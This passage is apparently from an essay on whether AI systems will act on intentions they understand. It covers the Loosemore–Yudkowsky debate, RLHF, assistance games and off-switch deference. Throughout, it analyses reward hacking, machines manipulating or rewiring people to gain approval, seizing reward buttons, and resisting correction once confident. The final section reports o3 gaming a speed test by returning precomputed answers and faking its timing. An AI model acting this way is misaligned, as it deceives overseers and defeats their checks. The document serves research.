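The obvious remedy is to make the machine's goals depend on the first column. Bensinger lists three ways to do something like this. Programmers could write out human preferences in full, program the machine to work out what people prefer and then satisfy it, or program it to follow the real meaning of instructions and then tell it in English to satisfy their preferences. The critics favour the third.

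His main objection to it is that programmers write only the seed AI, not the superintelligence it grows into, and they have to give the seed a goal before it is clever enough to understand them. They can't just tell it to start following what they mean, because it may not understand that instruction. They also can't ask the superintelligence how they should have written the seed, because by then the seed has already grown into it.

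Bensinger argues that if programmers told the seed AI to replace its goal with a better one once it was clever enough to know what a better one is, they would still have to put "better" into code, as a test by which the machine could recognise good values. If the test looked for people saying they were content, the machine might adopt any values that led people to say so. Muehlhauser and Helm had described the task in the same order the year before, with programmers first making the machine want what we want and only then letting it improve beyond our control.

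One reader objected that the machine's goal needn't describe human values. The goal could be to understand English and obey one instruction, to be friendly, and the machine could learn the details later. Bensinger doubted that this would be simpler, because "meaning" might turn out to be thousands of separate problems, and a machine could obey an instruction in many ways the speaker would hate.

The reader had a point, because referring to something is often easier than describing it. A postman can deliver a letter knowing only the address of the house, but he needs the right address. Similarly, a machine that is supposed to aim at what people mean could end up aiming at something that usually goes with it, such as people saying yes.

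The reader also thought that engineers would have to solve language anyway, since a machine nobody can talk to isn't much use. Bensinger answered that a general intelligence need not know much about humans. Later developments favour the reader, because today's language models learn a great deal about what people mean before developers train them to behave as assistants. Developers therefore don't have to give a model a goal before it understands the words. This makes the timing argument, as Bensinger put it, much weaker. The rest of his argument still holds, because a system that knows what "be helpful" means still has to acquire the aim of being helpful.

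Bensinger wrote that anyone who found the code that made a machine care about its programmers' true intentions would have solved the problem he was worried about. He never claimed that finding such code was impossible.

### The ghost in the machine

Yudkowsky suggested in *Ghosts in the Machine* (2008) that the remedy seems so easy because people think of programming as giving orders to a little person inside the computer, who reads the instructions and decides how to carry them out.

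He borrowed some stories from programming tutors. One student, who had to write a program that adjusted a recipe for oatmeal cookies, began it with an instruction to preheat the oven. Others filled their programs with explanatory notes in English, and one asked how else the computer would understand what he wanted. Another student's program was supposed to work out the cost of some apples and carrots, but it printed the total before calculating it, so the answer was always zero. The student thought the computer should have seen the right order and rearranged the lines.

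Yudkowsky thinks people who expect a superintelligence to correct a silly goal are mistaken, because whatever does the correcting would have to be part of the program. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, found better moves than its programmers could have, but every move resulted from the code they had written. They couldn't have got those moves by just telling a very fast processor to play well.

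A reader pointed out that the student with the apples and carrots would have been right in a functional programming language, where the programmer states how the quantities depend on one another and the computer works out the order. This supports Yudkowsky, since the computer does what the student expected only because somebody designed the language that way. It should also encourage the critics, because engineers wanted computers to handle one kind of obvious intention and succeeded.

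The same reasoning counts against the popular fear that a machine able to rewrite itself would remove any friendly goal its makers gave it. Yudkowsky, answering people who made this claim, asked where the decision to remove the goal would come from if the machine makes its decisions using that goal. A machine that really wanted to serve people would have no separate, hidden desire to rebel.

Loosemore's checking code doesn't need a ghost either, because engineers would build the sensible part themselves.

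### Loosemore's rejoinder

Loosemore complained that Bensinger had answered an argument Loosemore never made. He says that in the defenders' own scenario, engineers do their best to build a machine that wants to make people happy, and it goes wrong anyway. By his account, Muehlhauser had told a radio audience that such a machine might honestly believe it was making people happy when it put them on the drip. Loosemore argues that a defender of this scenario can't dismiss a simple safeguard by saying that the engineers might not include it.

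He then describes a machine that states its goal in words. Its makers compare the words with its code and find that they match. Later, the code recommends a plan that violates every part of the description. Loosemore thinks any sensible designer would have made the machine compare each plan with the description and, if they conflicted, treat its code as defective and shut down for adjustment. Defenders say a clever machine would find a way round this rule. He replies that it would have no reason to, because the check is as much a part of its goal as anything else.

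Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* also argues that the machine in the scenario is incoherent. The machine would know that its abstract concepts have blurred edges, that new information can overturn its beliefs, and that its probabilities may be wrong. It would also know that it sometimes has to cut a search short, so its conclusion can depend on where it stopped. Its programmers then tell it that the drip is a mistake caused by an error in its design. According to Loosemore, the scenario works only if the machine answers that it doesn't care, because it has reached a conclusion and its conclusions are correct.

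Loosemore calls this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. A machine that follows it can't consider that its reasoning may have led it to a foolish conclusion, however strong the evidence. He thinks no coherent mind could follow the doctrine while fully understanding its own fallibility. He adds, as in his 2012 article, that a machine with such a flaw would never have become superintelligent.

Defenders often accuse critics of expecting a machine to share human morals. Loosemore says his argument doesn't mention morals and only requires the machine to be consistent. He has little interest in a machine that nobody tried to make kind, and compares its designers to people who build a bridge without trying to use materials that can bear a person's weight.

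He thinks the defenders overlook the incoherence because they have only one kind of machine in mind, which he calls Canonical Logical AI. Such a machine describes both the world and its goals in statements made of symbols, each of which stands for something definite. It uses a formula to score every possible state of the world, and it tries to make the score as high as it can.

Loosemore's alternative is a Swarm Relaxation Intelligence, a system of many simple elements that might mean nothing individually. The elements would keep adjusting to one another until they satisfied as many as possible of a very large number of weak constraints. The system's values would work the same way, so no single badly written goal could ruin them. He expects that its idea of friendliness would be connected with everything it knew about harm, deception and force.

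When Loosemore wrote, nobody had built a machine of either kind with human-level general intelligence. But he counts human beings as swarm systems, so he had about seven billion working examples of the swarm kind and none of the logical kind. He predicts that a logical machine, if somebody built one, would notice the contradiction in its design and turn itself into a swarm system, with its checking code placed as securely as possible. It would do this to become more stable, whatever it thought of human values.

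### Doubting a fact and doubting a goal

One of Loosemore's readers noticed that the Doctrine seems to cover two failings. A machine might do something stupid because it is certain that it is right, or it might realise that the action is stupid and be compelled to do it anyway. Loosemore answered that he had meant something close to the second. But such a machine doesn't claim to be infallible, so the contradiction he describes must have another source.

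Suppose the pleasure maximiser allows for errors in its reasoning and assigns a one-in-five chance that the drip would produce no pleasure at all. The drip's expected score is then 0.8 × 95 = 76, still well above the 40 for medicine. Medicine would become the better choice only if the machine put the drip's chance of failure above about 58 per cent. The machine can run trials, recheck its calculations and accept its programmers' corrections about brain chemistry without giving up its goal.

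The machine learns little from the programmers' protests. It had already predicted that people would object to the drip, and it can agree that the people who wrote its goal made an error. Similarly, a woman may learn that her parents conceived her because a contraceptive failed, and accept that she was a mistake from their point of view, without concluding that she ought to correct it.

Doubt about the goal would have a very different effect. Suppose the machine isn't sure which column it is supposed to maximise, and gives a probability *q* to pleasure and 1 − *q* to approval. If a point in one column is worth the same as a point in the other, the expected scores are:

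- drip: 95*q* − 100(1 − *q*)
- medicine: 40*q* + 10(1 − *q*)

The two are equal when *q* is two-thirds, so the machine picks medicine if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that approval is what counts. This is the humility Loosemore wants, and in this case it would protect people. But the machine has this humility only because its designers treated the goal as something the machine could be wrong about. Knowing that its memory or arithmetic might fail would not have made it doubt the goal.

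Loosemore could fairly say that nobody should build a machine that lacks such doubts. That would make the pleasure maximiser a bad design, but not an incoherent one.

His argument about the machine's development also looks weaker in the example. While the machine is too weak to put anyone on a drip, it chooses medicine and people are pleased. It hasn't spent its development ignoring inconvenient truths, because until the drip becomes possible, the plan with the highest score is one that people like. A mistake about electricity would have hurt its performance early on, but a difference between its goal and its makers' goal has no such effect as long as the same plan is best for both. Bensinger makes the related point that it is easy to set up a machine so that it gets rewarding feedback from the world for being cleverer, and hard to set one up so that it gets such feedback for better answers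 to ethical questions.

Still, Loosemore's argument rules out many bad goals. Another reader of his essay recalled that the mathematician George Dantzig once used a computer to find the best diet for losing weight and got one that included 500 gallons of vinegar. The diet was absurd, but it correctly solved the problem as Dantzig had written it. Engineers would notice a goal that kept producing answers like this and would change it long before the machine became powerful. So a dangerous goal has to give sensible results until the machine has more options. Yudkowsky's smiley-face story already included this condition, but writers who tell only the ending tend to leave it out.

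### What a machine would repair

Loosemore's good outcome depends on the machine repairing itself. But the machine has to decide what counts as a fault by the standard it already has, as Häggström's paperclip maximiser does. The pleasure maximiser would fix a bug in its arithmetic, because wrong sums reduce pleasure. Suppose somebody offers to rewrite its goal so that it maximises approval. It judges the offer by measured pleasure. It expects a score of 95 if it keeps the old goal. With the new goal it would choose medicine, which scores 40, so it refuses.

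One of the first replies to Loosemore used the label B001 for benevolence as the programmers defined it in the code, and B002 for benevolence as they should have defined it. A superintelligence that maximises B001 may realise that its makers would have preferred B002, but on this argument it would have no clear reason to switch. It might well adopt Loosemore's swarm design if that made it a better planner, but it would try to keep B001 as its goal.

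Another reader compared the goal to a faulty adding routine that engineers force an otherwise brilliant machine to use for every sum. The machine checks its wrong answers with the same routine, so it finds them correct. The comparison is imperfect because a clever machine could eventually work out that its sums were wrong, for example when money ran out sooner than it had calculated. A goal makes no predictions, so nothing that happens can show the machine that its goal is false.

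These replies, like Häggström's, assume a single fixed standard. Muehlhauser and Helm did assume a goal of this kind, in the form of a formula that ranks states of affairs, so Loosemore is right that their scenario depends on a particular type of design. In a system with thousands of weak constraints, some of the constraints could correct others, and the argument about repair wouldn't apply in the same way. He also made a better guess than his opponents about which designs would succeed. Language models are neural networks, in which knowledge is spread over a vast number of elements, and they resemble his swarm more than his logical machine. (They aren't swarm systems in his full sense, since they don't work by settling constraints.)

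Loosemore adds that such a system could go badly wrong only if most of its constraints, probably thousands of them, failed independently at the same time. This would be extremely unlikely if the failures really were independent. But constraints that a system learned from the same teachers, or through the same measure of success, could all be wrong in the same direction. Humans are also a less reassuring example than he suggests. One reader remarked that some of the world's seven billion people would kill you for inconveniencing them.

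### Checking with people first

Loosemore's best proposal is the check. Suppose the machine still maximises measured pleasure but must first discard any plan with negative approval. The result depends on when it measures approval, as a fourth plan shows.

| Plan | Approval predicted now | Approval recorded afterwards | Measured pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better medicine | +10 | +10 | 40 |
| Dopamine drip | −100 | −100 | 95 |
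| Dopamine drip, with people's brains altered so that they approve | −100 | +100 | 95 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the check uses the approval the machine now predicts from people as they are, it blocks both versions of the drip and the machine chooses medicine. With this check, the machine's understanding of people affects what it does, and better understanding makes it safer. If it had wrongly predicted +60 for the drip, the drip would have passed.

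A check based on the approval people express afterwards blocks the ordinary drip but allows the version that alters their brains, which beats medicine by 95 to 40. This machine also uses its understanding of people, but to work out which alteration will make them approve.

The difference explains much of the quarrel between Loosemore and Yudkowsky about rewiring the programmers. Loosemore's machine checks with people before acting, while Yudkowsky's pursues a satisfaction that it can produce itself, and each of them is right about his own machine. But Loosemore was wrong to say that the rewiring happens because the machine ranks efficiency above the check. In the example, the machine puts the check on recorded approval first and follows it, yet still alters everyone's brain.

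Other safeguards fail in the same way when they depend on a signal that the machine can control. A reader of *Ghosts in the Machine* imagined a robot with a rule against using much force on any human it sees. The robot can adjust its own vision, so it does so until it no longer sees the human. A commenter on Bensinger's argument described a reward button that people press when a machine behaves well. The button works until the machine can outwit the people and take control of the button.

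Loosemore's version of the check avoids this problem, but it requires somebody to explain each plan to people before they can approve it. One reader agreed that the check would work if the machine could explain its plans so well that people approved only acceptable ones, but thought that producing such explanations was most of the difficulty. The machine may use concepts that don't correspond to human ones, so an explanation in human terms could leave out the part people would object to.

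Loosemore suggested that the machine should first check whether a plan gives people choices or forces something on them. If the plan involved force, the machine would consult a sample of people and proceed more carefully. He expected that a machine with enough weak constraints would count psychological manipulation as force without being told to. It might do so in flagrant cases, but clear explanation is hard to separate from persuasion, and in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues many people changed their minds about a policy after one conversation with an AI. "Approval predicted now" would have to mean what people would say before the machine had tried to influence them.

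The check also leaves the machine's original goal in place. The machine still picks the plan with the most pleasure among those that pass, so it will tend to find plans that pass by mistake. Suppose it compares a million plans and wrongly predicts that people would approve of one in ten thousand. A hundred unacceptable plans then pass, and the machine will choose one of them if it scores higher on pleasure than every acceptable plan. Better predictions of approval would reduce the number of such plans. Making the machine's goal to do what people want would be safer still, because it would then have no reason to favour plans they would hate. The check would then be close to what Loosemore meant by a sincere aim.

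### What "built to serve people" means

In P3, the phrase "built to serve people" can describe either the machine's goal or its makers' hopes. If it means that the machine's goal is to do what people want, P3 is close to true by definition. Loosemore has shown that a story about such a machine contradicts itself if the machine knows that people don't want the drip, has other options, and gives it to them anyway. He has also shown that defenders have to explain why obvious safeguards would fail, rather than just assume a machine without them.

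If the phrase means only that the makers hoped the machine would serve people, P3 can be false. The makers of the pleasure maximiser may have had kind intentions. Bensinger and Yudkowsky have shown that a machine can understand those intentions, know that its own reasoning is fallible and still choose the drip without contradicting itself, but not that well-meaning engineers are likely to build such a machine. Bensinger gave reasons to expect that they would, such as that far more researchers were working on making machines intelligent than on making them friendly, but these concern engineering and the state of research in 2013.

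A critic who calls the scenarios self-refuting needs P3 to be true even when "built to serve people" describes only what the makers hoped for. The defenders' scenarios begin with people who want a helpful machine and don't get one. Replying that a machine with the right goal would behave well assumes that those people succeeded.

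## Whether a machine's understanding of people can be made its goal

Critics can drop the claim that the scenarios are self-refuting and still have a good argument. They can predict that machines will understand people before they are powerful enough to be dangerous, so their makers will have time to train them to act on that understanding. In this revised version of the charge, P3 is something engineers can make true.

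Language models have made the forecast that machines will understand people look better than it did in 2013. Bensinger warned that year that no ghost in the machine would know what programmers meant by "frend-lee-ness thee-ree". A language model has a fair idea of what they meant, but its makers still have to build a machine that acts on that knowledge.

### A judge that anyone can question

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute should now consider AI safety easier than they once did. He granted that they had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values. His argument concerned what they called value identification, the task of finding a function that takes any outcome and returns how good it is. Engineers could then, in principle, give that function to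 a machine built to maximise whatever function it receives.

A machine's private understanding of people doesn't provide such a function, because the machine might lie about what it understands or not reveal it. But when asked whether an outcome was good, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, usually gave an answer that a sensible person would accept, in words that anyone could read and check. Barnett expected that later models, which would handle images as well as text, could soon serve as an adequate "human value function", by which he meant one about as good as an average person.

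Barnett also pointed out that GPT-4 generally did what people intended. In a 2017 talk, Soares had discussed the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magical broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares remarked that "as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic". Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail badly at filling a cauldron. When he restated his argument a year later, he relied mainly on the point that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them, and don't just predict what the user meant.

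Barnett claimed that one part of the problem had turned out easier than expected. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human welfare, or that the whole problem was nearly solved.

His point about the cauldron matters more for P3 than his point about the judge. A model that stops pouring when the cauldron is full, because that is obviously what Mickey wanted, acts on his intention, at least in this task. The two sides disagree about whether the same would hold for a request where the model had much more power and many more options.

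### What anyone had predicted

Much of the argument that followed was about what people had previously claimed. Yudkowsky replied under Barnett's essay that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human would give a thumbs-up. Barnett answered that he had never said otherwise. Another commenter pointed out that everybody agreed about superintelligences, and that the dispute was about what machines would understand before they became superintelligent.

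Barnett has some good evidence on that narrower point. In 2010 somebody suggested to Yudkowsky that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky said he would try to remember the line. Soares wrote in a 2016 paper that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Barnett also quotes a page from Arbital, an explanatory website, that he thinks Yudkowsky wrote. It describes a function that would turn a complete physical description of the universe into a measure of what we truly value. The page says that having such a function "probably solves the whole problem", but that as of 2017 no formal proposal for learning one had survived criticism.

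That function is much more ambitious than a chatbot that answers questions about right and wrong, so GPT-4 didn't provide it. The institute's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett also quotes, says that a system clever enough to work out the intended goals is not sufficient, because its makers must also deliberately build it to pursue them. The institute therefore drew this distinction before GPT-4 appeared.

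Bensinger, who by then had worked at the institute for years, conceded more than Yudkowsky did. He said that neither of them had predicted AI would get so good at language so early, before it could match people at science in general, and that this had changed some of their views. He also criticized his own 2013 essay for never saying outright that a young AI would fail to share our values even if it understood them, and for seeming to assume that programmers could write a machine's goal by hand, which he now thought false.

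Yudkowsky and his colleagues seem to have always expected the finished superintelligence to understand us, but they also expected fluent understanding to come too late to be of much use to engineers. They were wrong about the timing, and the repaired charge depends only on that error.

### Getting the judge's verdicts to count

Yudkowsky's more important reply was that getting something into a machine's predictions is different from getting it into the machine's preferences. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine would need good bearings, if it could exist at all, but better bearings are no reason to be more hopeful about it. He argued that human values are harder to put into a machine's preferences than something simple would be, because they are complicated.

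One commenter used Barnett's position to answer this. If the trouble is that a goal must contain a great deal of information, a programmer can now refer to all of it with a very short piece of code that asks GPT what is good. Somebody objected that code to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers is just as short, and no one thinks that solves anything. Bensinger similarly asked what problem it solves to have a machine ask another machine, since it could always have asked a person.

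A language model inside the system differs from a stranger on the telephone, who doesn't know the background to the decision, can't absorb it in time and can't answer a million calls a day. The model could look at every plan, along with the reasoning behind it. Nobody could have written Loosemore's checking code in 2012, but with a language model it becomes a fairly ordinary piece of software. It still has the weakness of any check, because the rest of the machine may go on searching for plans that the model wrongly approves.

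A machine with the right goal would not need checking, but the defenders gave two reasons why a goal is harder to instil than a belief. One, which also counts against Loosemore's argument, is that evidence from the world can correct a machine's false beliefs but not its goals.

The other reason concerns which goal training will produce when several would fit. Suppose that training tends to find the simplest goal that leads to good scores, and that each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its chances. Say it takes 20 bits to pick out "what people want" within everything the machine knows, and 15 to pick out "what gets approval". Approval is then favoured by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. Now give the machine a much better understanding of the world, so that the two goals take only 12 and 7 bits. Both have become easier to describe, but the odds are still 32 to 1. The commenter who made this argument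 concluded that a better understanding of people doesn't help unless it makes the right goal easier to describe *relative to* the wrong ones. (The numbers are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, and if learning from human writing made "what people want" cheaper by more than its rivals, the same reasoning would favour Barnett.)

A third commenter doubted that a machine's good answers are evidence of what is inside it. He imagined a computer of limitless power that predicts text by simulating the physics of whole universes. It would answer moral questions at least as well as GPT-4, but it would contain only simulated particles, with no concept of human welfare that an engineer could find and connect to a goal. The example shows that good answers alone don't prove a machine contains such a concept. But it is a poor guide to real language models, which don't have the computing power to work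 that way. They have to use compact concepts, and some of these seem to be ones that people use too. Researchers who look inside current models often find representations that people can recognise, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) notes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, though he warns that recognisable representations are also the most likely to be noticed.

Several people objected to the claim that GPT-4 "only predicts" what we want. One asked what anyone knew about the inside of the model that would justify the claim. GPT-4's makers first trained it to predict text, but the resulting system may still choose, want or decide in some sense that matters. The objection seems right, and it applies equally to anyone who is sure that the model does care about what we want.

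The defender who conceded the most on this point, and who also stated the problem best, agreed that current models care about our preferences but doubted that much more powerful ones would do so *robustly*. He meant that they would have to care about nothing else, extend their care correctly to new situations, and keep it when they searched much harder for ways to reach their goals. He said he would become more hopeful if developers could make a model that users couldn't trick into breaking its rules, even without extra filters on its inputs or outputs.

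### Training on people's judgements

Under the repaired charge, developers would give machines a do-what-I-mean instruction, which refers to people's intentions without describing them. Soares, in the comments on Barnett's essay, guessed that this kind of indirection is the right way to deal with the difficulty of describing goodness to a computer. He thought it was harder to get a powerful AI to aim at anything its makers chose. Developers now try to do this mainly by training on people's judgements, and the usual method has four steps.

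1. The developers train a model to predict an enormous quantity of text. It picks up a great deal about what people mean, but it has no particular tendency to help anyone. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would.
2. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developers train the model to imitate them.
3. The model produces two answers to the same request, and a human rater picks the better one. After many thousands of these choices, the developers train a second model, the judge, to give each answer a score that predicts which one raters would prefer. In the usual formula, the probability that they prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where *a* and *b* are the two scores. If A scores one point more than B, the judge expects raters to choose it 73 per cent of the time.
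4. The developers adjust the first model so that its answers get higher scores from the judge, usually with a penalty for straying too far from how it answered before.

Understanding can start to affect behaviour in the last two steps. Raters tend to prefer the answer that does what the request meant, so training strengthens whatever in the model works out that meaning and uses it. If the pleasure maximiser from the earlier example had been trained this way, its information about what people approve of would affect its choices.

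Written principles can replace some of the raters' judgments. Anthropic described this method, called constitutional AI, in 2022. The developers write rules in plain English, such as one telling the model to prefer the answer less likely to help somebody commit a crime. The model drafts an answer, criticises it using a rule and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten version. A model then compares pairs of answers using the same rules, and its choices help to train the judge. The method relies on the model's understanding of the rules, and is close to the plain English instruction that Bensinger's critics wanted in 2013.

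Carlsmith thinks this order of events makes a good outcome more likely. Natural selection, Yudkowsky's favourite comparison, could never have aimed human motives directly at genetic fitness, because early humans had no concept of it. A language model has concepts of helpfulness and honesty before anyone starts to shape its behaviour, so its motives can form around them. Carlsmith grants that a machine can have a concept without being motivated by it. But he is struck by how readily fairly basic training produces decent behaviour, even in situations somewhat unlike the training examples. He complains that people who treat every lapse as evidence that the problem is hard seldom treat good behaviour as evidence that it is easy.

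All of this still relies on proxies. A rater sees an answer but usually not its consequences. Suppose a tenant asks whether her contract lets her move out early, and the model gives two replies, one confident but wrong and the other correct but full of qualifications. A rater who isn't a lawyer may well prefer the wrong one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, replying to Barnett with a draft for his newsletter, said that GPT-4 was therefore learning which preferences people would express after little thought. He agreed that this mostly works out fine for now, but he expected the literal genie problem to return "from a different angle" with far more powerful systems.

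Greater understanding doesn't protect against this. A machine that knows people well can predict both what the tenant needs and what the rater will pick. Where the two differ, training rewards it for producing what the rater will pick.

The judge is a proxy for the raters, and it is least reliable on answers unlike those it learned from. Suppose one answer in a thousand is strange and the judge mistakenly gives it the highest score. This error matters more when the system compares more answers before choosing the one with the highest score.

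| Answers compared | Chance of ending up with a strange one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row, and only the amount of searching changes. This is why developers include the penalty in the fourth step and collect fresh comparisons as a model's answers change. These measures help, but they limit how far the model can improve on what the raters have already seen.

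For programming and mathematics, developers often reward the model when its work passes an automatic test, so there is no rater to flatter. But a program can pass ten list-sorting tests either by sorting the lists or by storing the ten expected answers, and the model gets the same reward either way. Models have learned to use shortcuts like the second. Written principles have a similar gap, since the model is rewarded when a comparing model judges that its answer complies, whether or not it does. If the comparing model shares the blind spots of the model it is grading, it will miss the same mistakes.

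### How close is close enough

Every method of training leaves some error in what the machine aims at, so much of the risk depends on how much error people could survive. Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile, meaning that a superintelligence whose goals left out one component of human values, such as our dislike of boredom, might fill the future with repetitions of a single perfect moment.

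Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, answers that one could say the same of faces, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a face at all. But AI systems that generate faces hardly ever leave out the nose. She looked through pictures from a website that generates photographs of people who don't exist, and almost none had anything blatantly wrong, though she did once see a person whose face was green goo. An adult writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. A system that learns from many examples makes smaller mistakes, of a different kind.

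She adds that human values are more like a region than a point. People disagree, and the same person might reach different conclusions after a year of reflection depending on how the year went. A future run by a machine with slightly wrong values might therefore be no worse than a future run by one's neighbours. She makes an exception for a machine that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its trainers want, because its real values could be almost anything.

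The comparison with faces is a good reply to the claim that machines can't learn subtle things, but a weaker one to the worry about searching. A face generator produces one ordinary face at a time, which puts it in the top row of the table above. If you instead search for the picture that a face *recogniser* scores highest, you can get a pattern that no person would take for a face, even when the recogniser is excellent with photographs. A machine that looks for the state of the world with the highest score resembles this search, whereas one that works out what a decent person would do resembles the generator.

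Grace thinks it is unclear whether the market will favour the second kind. Buyers may want it because it would do more of the planning for them, but a slightly wrong goal could harm them. A system could also be useful by pushing towards an outcome without searching for strange new ways to achieve it. She notes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success by methods nobody foresaw.

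Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence's values must be exactly right if it is going to optimise the whole future for them. He replies that nobody should build such a system, and that the aim should be AI that follows instructions safely. What matters most for this is that the AI turns down chances to deceive people, escape or seize power. Similarly, a bank needs a cashier who won't take money from the till, even if her reasons are odd and she doesn't share its customers' ideas of a good life.

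This requires much less of a machine than P3 seemed to. It would have to understand what people mean by an instruction and recognise a forbidden act, but it would not have to know or want what humanity would endorse on reflection, about which there may be no fact. Current models are much better at the first task.

Carlsmith compares the machine's motives to an image classifier. Researchers can fool classifiers with specially altered pictures that would never fool a person, so classifiers evidently don't see as we do, but they are still reliable enough to use. The comparison slightly understates the risk, because a classifier that mislabels one cat in a thousand does little harm. If a machine has a one-in-1,000 probability of taking any given chance to do something disastrous, it has a 63 per cent probability of taking at least one of 1,000 independent chances. Carlsmith does say that the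 machine must behave safely on every dangerous opportunity it actually meets, and giving it fewer such opportunities is one way to help.

He acknowledges other difficulties. A machine that still has long-term aims of its own may look for the nearest plan its scruples don't forbid, as someone who refuses to lie may become skilled at misleading people with true statements. Strange motives also make the machine's behavior in new situations harder to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even this more modest kind of AI is beyond current methods, partly because escaping human control would be useful for almost any goal. In the 2023 discussion, Yudkowsky objected that the concepts such a machine needs, such as having a low impact on the world, play no part in everyday human life and so are missing from the training text. Someone replied that people do write about them, and that the willingness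 to accept correction is close to "make sure you keep doing what these people say". The reply is persuasive that a model could have the concept, but it leaves open whether the model would keep applying it against its own interests.

Carlsmith, who announced in the essay that he was about to join Anthropic, is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, but by less than that move may suggest. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on machines that have alien motives and are smarter than we are to refuse power when they could have it. He would like to get out of that position quickly, and to use somewhat weaker machines to help make the next ones safe.

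### A machine that isn't sure what people want

Russell, whose example of a climate machine helped start the argument with Mitchell, has proposed with his colleagues a different way to make a machine act on its understanding of people. In an assistance game, the machine's goal is to give a human what he wants, which it isn't told and has to infer from his behavior. If he reaches for the off switch, that is evidence that the machine was about to do something he wouldn't like.

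Suppose the machine is considering an action that it estimates has a 90 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −30. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6. The machine could instead propose the action and let the human decide. If he always judges correctly, he allows it only when it is good, so the expected value rises to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The machine therefore has a reason to defer even without a rule requiring it to.

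Deferring has an advantage only while the machine is unsure whether the action is good. Once it is certain that the action is good, acting and deferring are both worth 10, provided the human makes no mistakes. If the human wrongly stops one good action in ten, deferring is worth 9 and acting is still worth 10.

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Human's mistakes | Value of acting | Value of deferring |
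|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 6 | 9 |
| 90% | Stops one good action in ten | 6 | 8.1 |
| 100% | None | 10 | 10 |
| 100% | Stops one good action in ten | 10 | 9 |

The machine defers to this fallible human as long as it estimates more than a 1 in 31 chance that the action is bad. Below that, it goes ahead without him.

This leads to an objection called the problem of fully updated deference, which is also the title of the Arbital page that Barnett quotes. The machine defers because it has something to learn. A superintelligence would learn quickly, and once it had taken in all the evidence it could get, it would have no reason to let anybody correct it. This would be dangerous if it had become certain of the wrong values. If it had learned the right ones, this would be harmless, and in the last row of the table the human would be better off if the machine ignored him.

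A machine could predict people well and still misjudge what they would endorse if its makers gave it a bad rule for learning. Suppose the rule assumes that people generally choose what they want. The machine watches a smoker light several thousand cigarettes and becomes certain that he wants to smoke. He tells it that he has been trying to give up for years. But it has already observed that smokers often say this and then light another, so his protest doesn't change its estimate, and it orders him another carton. In one sense the machine understands him very well, since it can predict to the minute when he will next go outside. But it has misjudged what he would endorse, and it doesn't count his objections as evidence of the mistake.

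So the makers still have to specify a rule for how the machine learns human values, even if they don't have to describe the values themselves. The Arbital page itself suggests that such a rule may be much simpler to write, which would be a real gain. But an error in the rule is worse than an ordinary mistake, because it also affects how the machine interprets attempts to correct the error.

*The Pointers Problem* warns that telling an AI to maximise human values while it is still unsure of them may also give it perverse incentives, including one to manipulate people. In the example, deferring was worth 9 because there was a one in ten chance that the human would say no. If the machine's score depends on what he wants *after* it has spoken to him, it can raise that 9 to 10 by persuading him to want the action. It gains nothing this way in a properly designed assistance game, where the action's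 value depends on what he wanted at the start. An action worth −30 is still worth −30 if he comes to like it. The designers therefore have to specify which of his wishes count, just as Loosemore's check had to use the approval people would give before the machine had influenced them.

Russell's side has a good reply to the part of the objection about certainty. A machine should need far more evidence when the stakes are higher, and the calculation already requires this. If the bad outcome in the example were worth −30,000 instead of −30, the machine would keep deferring to the same fallible human until it put the chance of disaster below about 1 in 30,000. That is reassuring as long as the machine's estimate is accurate, but the estimate comes from the same learning rule that produced such high confidence about the cigarettes.

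## Whether current AI systems act against intentions they understand

P3 is the claim that a machine built to serve people would act on its understanding of what they want. Developers build today's AI assistants to serve users, and the assistants usually understand a clear request. Researchers can therefore look for cases where a system knew what somebody wanted and did something else.

### What would count as disregard

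A failure counts against P3 only if the system can state what the person wanted, acts otherwise, and has no mistaken belief about its situation that explains the act. Such a failure is disregard. If the system acted otherwise because it didn't understand the request or was mistaken about its situation, the failure is a misunderstanding. Many failures remain unclassified because nobody knows what the system believed it was doing.

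A false belief excuses an act only if the act would have been acceptable had the belief been true. A man who leaves a restaurant in someone else's coat, thinking it is his own, has made an innocent mistake, because he would have done nothing wrong if the coat were his. A thief who pulls his hat down to hide from a security camera, not realizing it is broken, has no such excuse, because he knows the coat he is taking belongs to someone else.

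Older examples of reward hacking (scoring well on a measure without doing the task it was meant to capture) are weak evidence about P3. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mentions software that learned to find pneumonia in chest scans partly by recognising scans from hospitals with more pneumonia patients. It did much worse on unfamiliar scans. The software did not understand what doctors wanted, so it could not have been acting against intentions it understood.

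### Asking a model whether it cheated

Language models can describe what a user wanted, and the evaluation organisation METR asked one to do so. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how o3, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, behaved in tests of programming and AI research. One task was to write a very fast program for a calculation. o3's program looked up and returned the answer that the scoring software had already worked out. It also interfered with the timing, so that it seemed to have taken almost no time.

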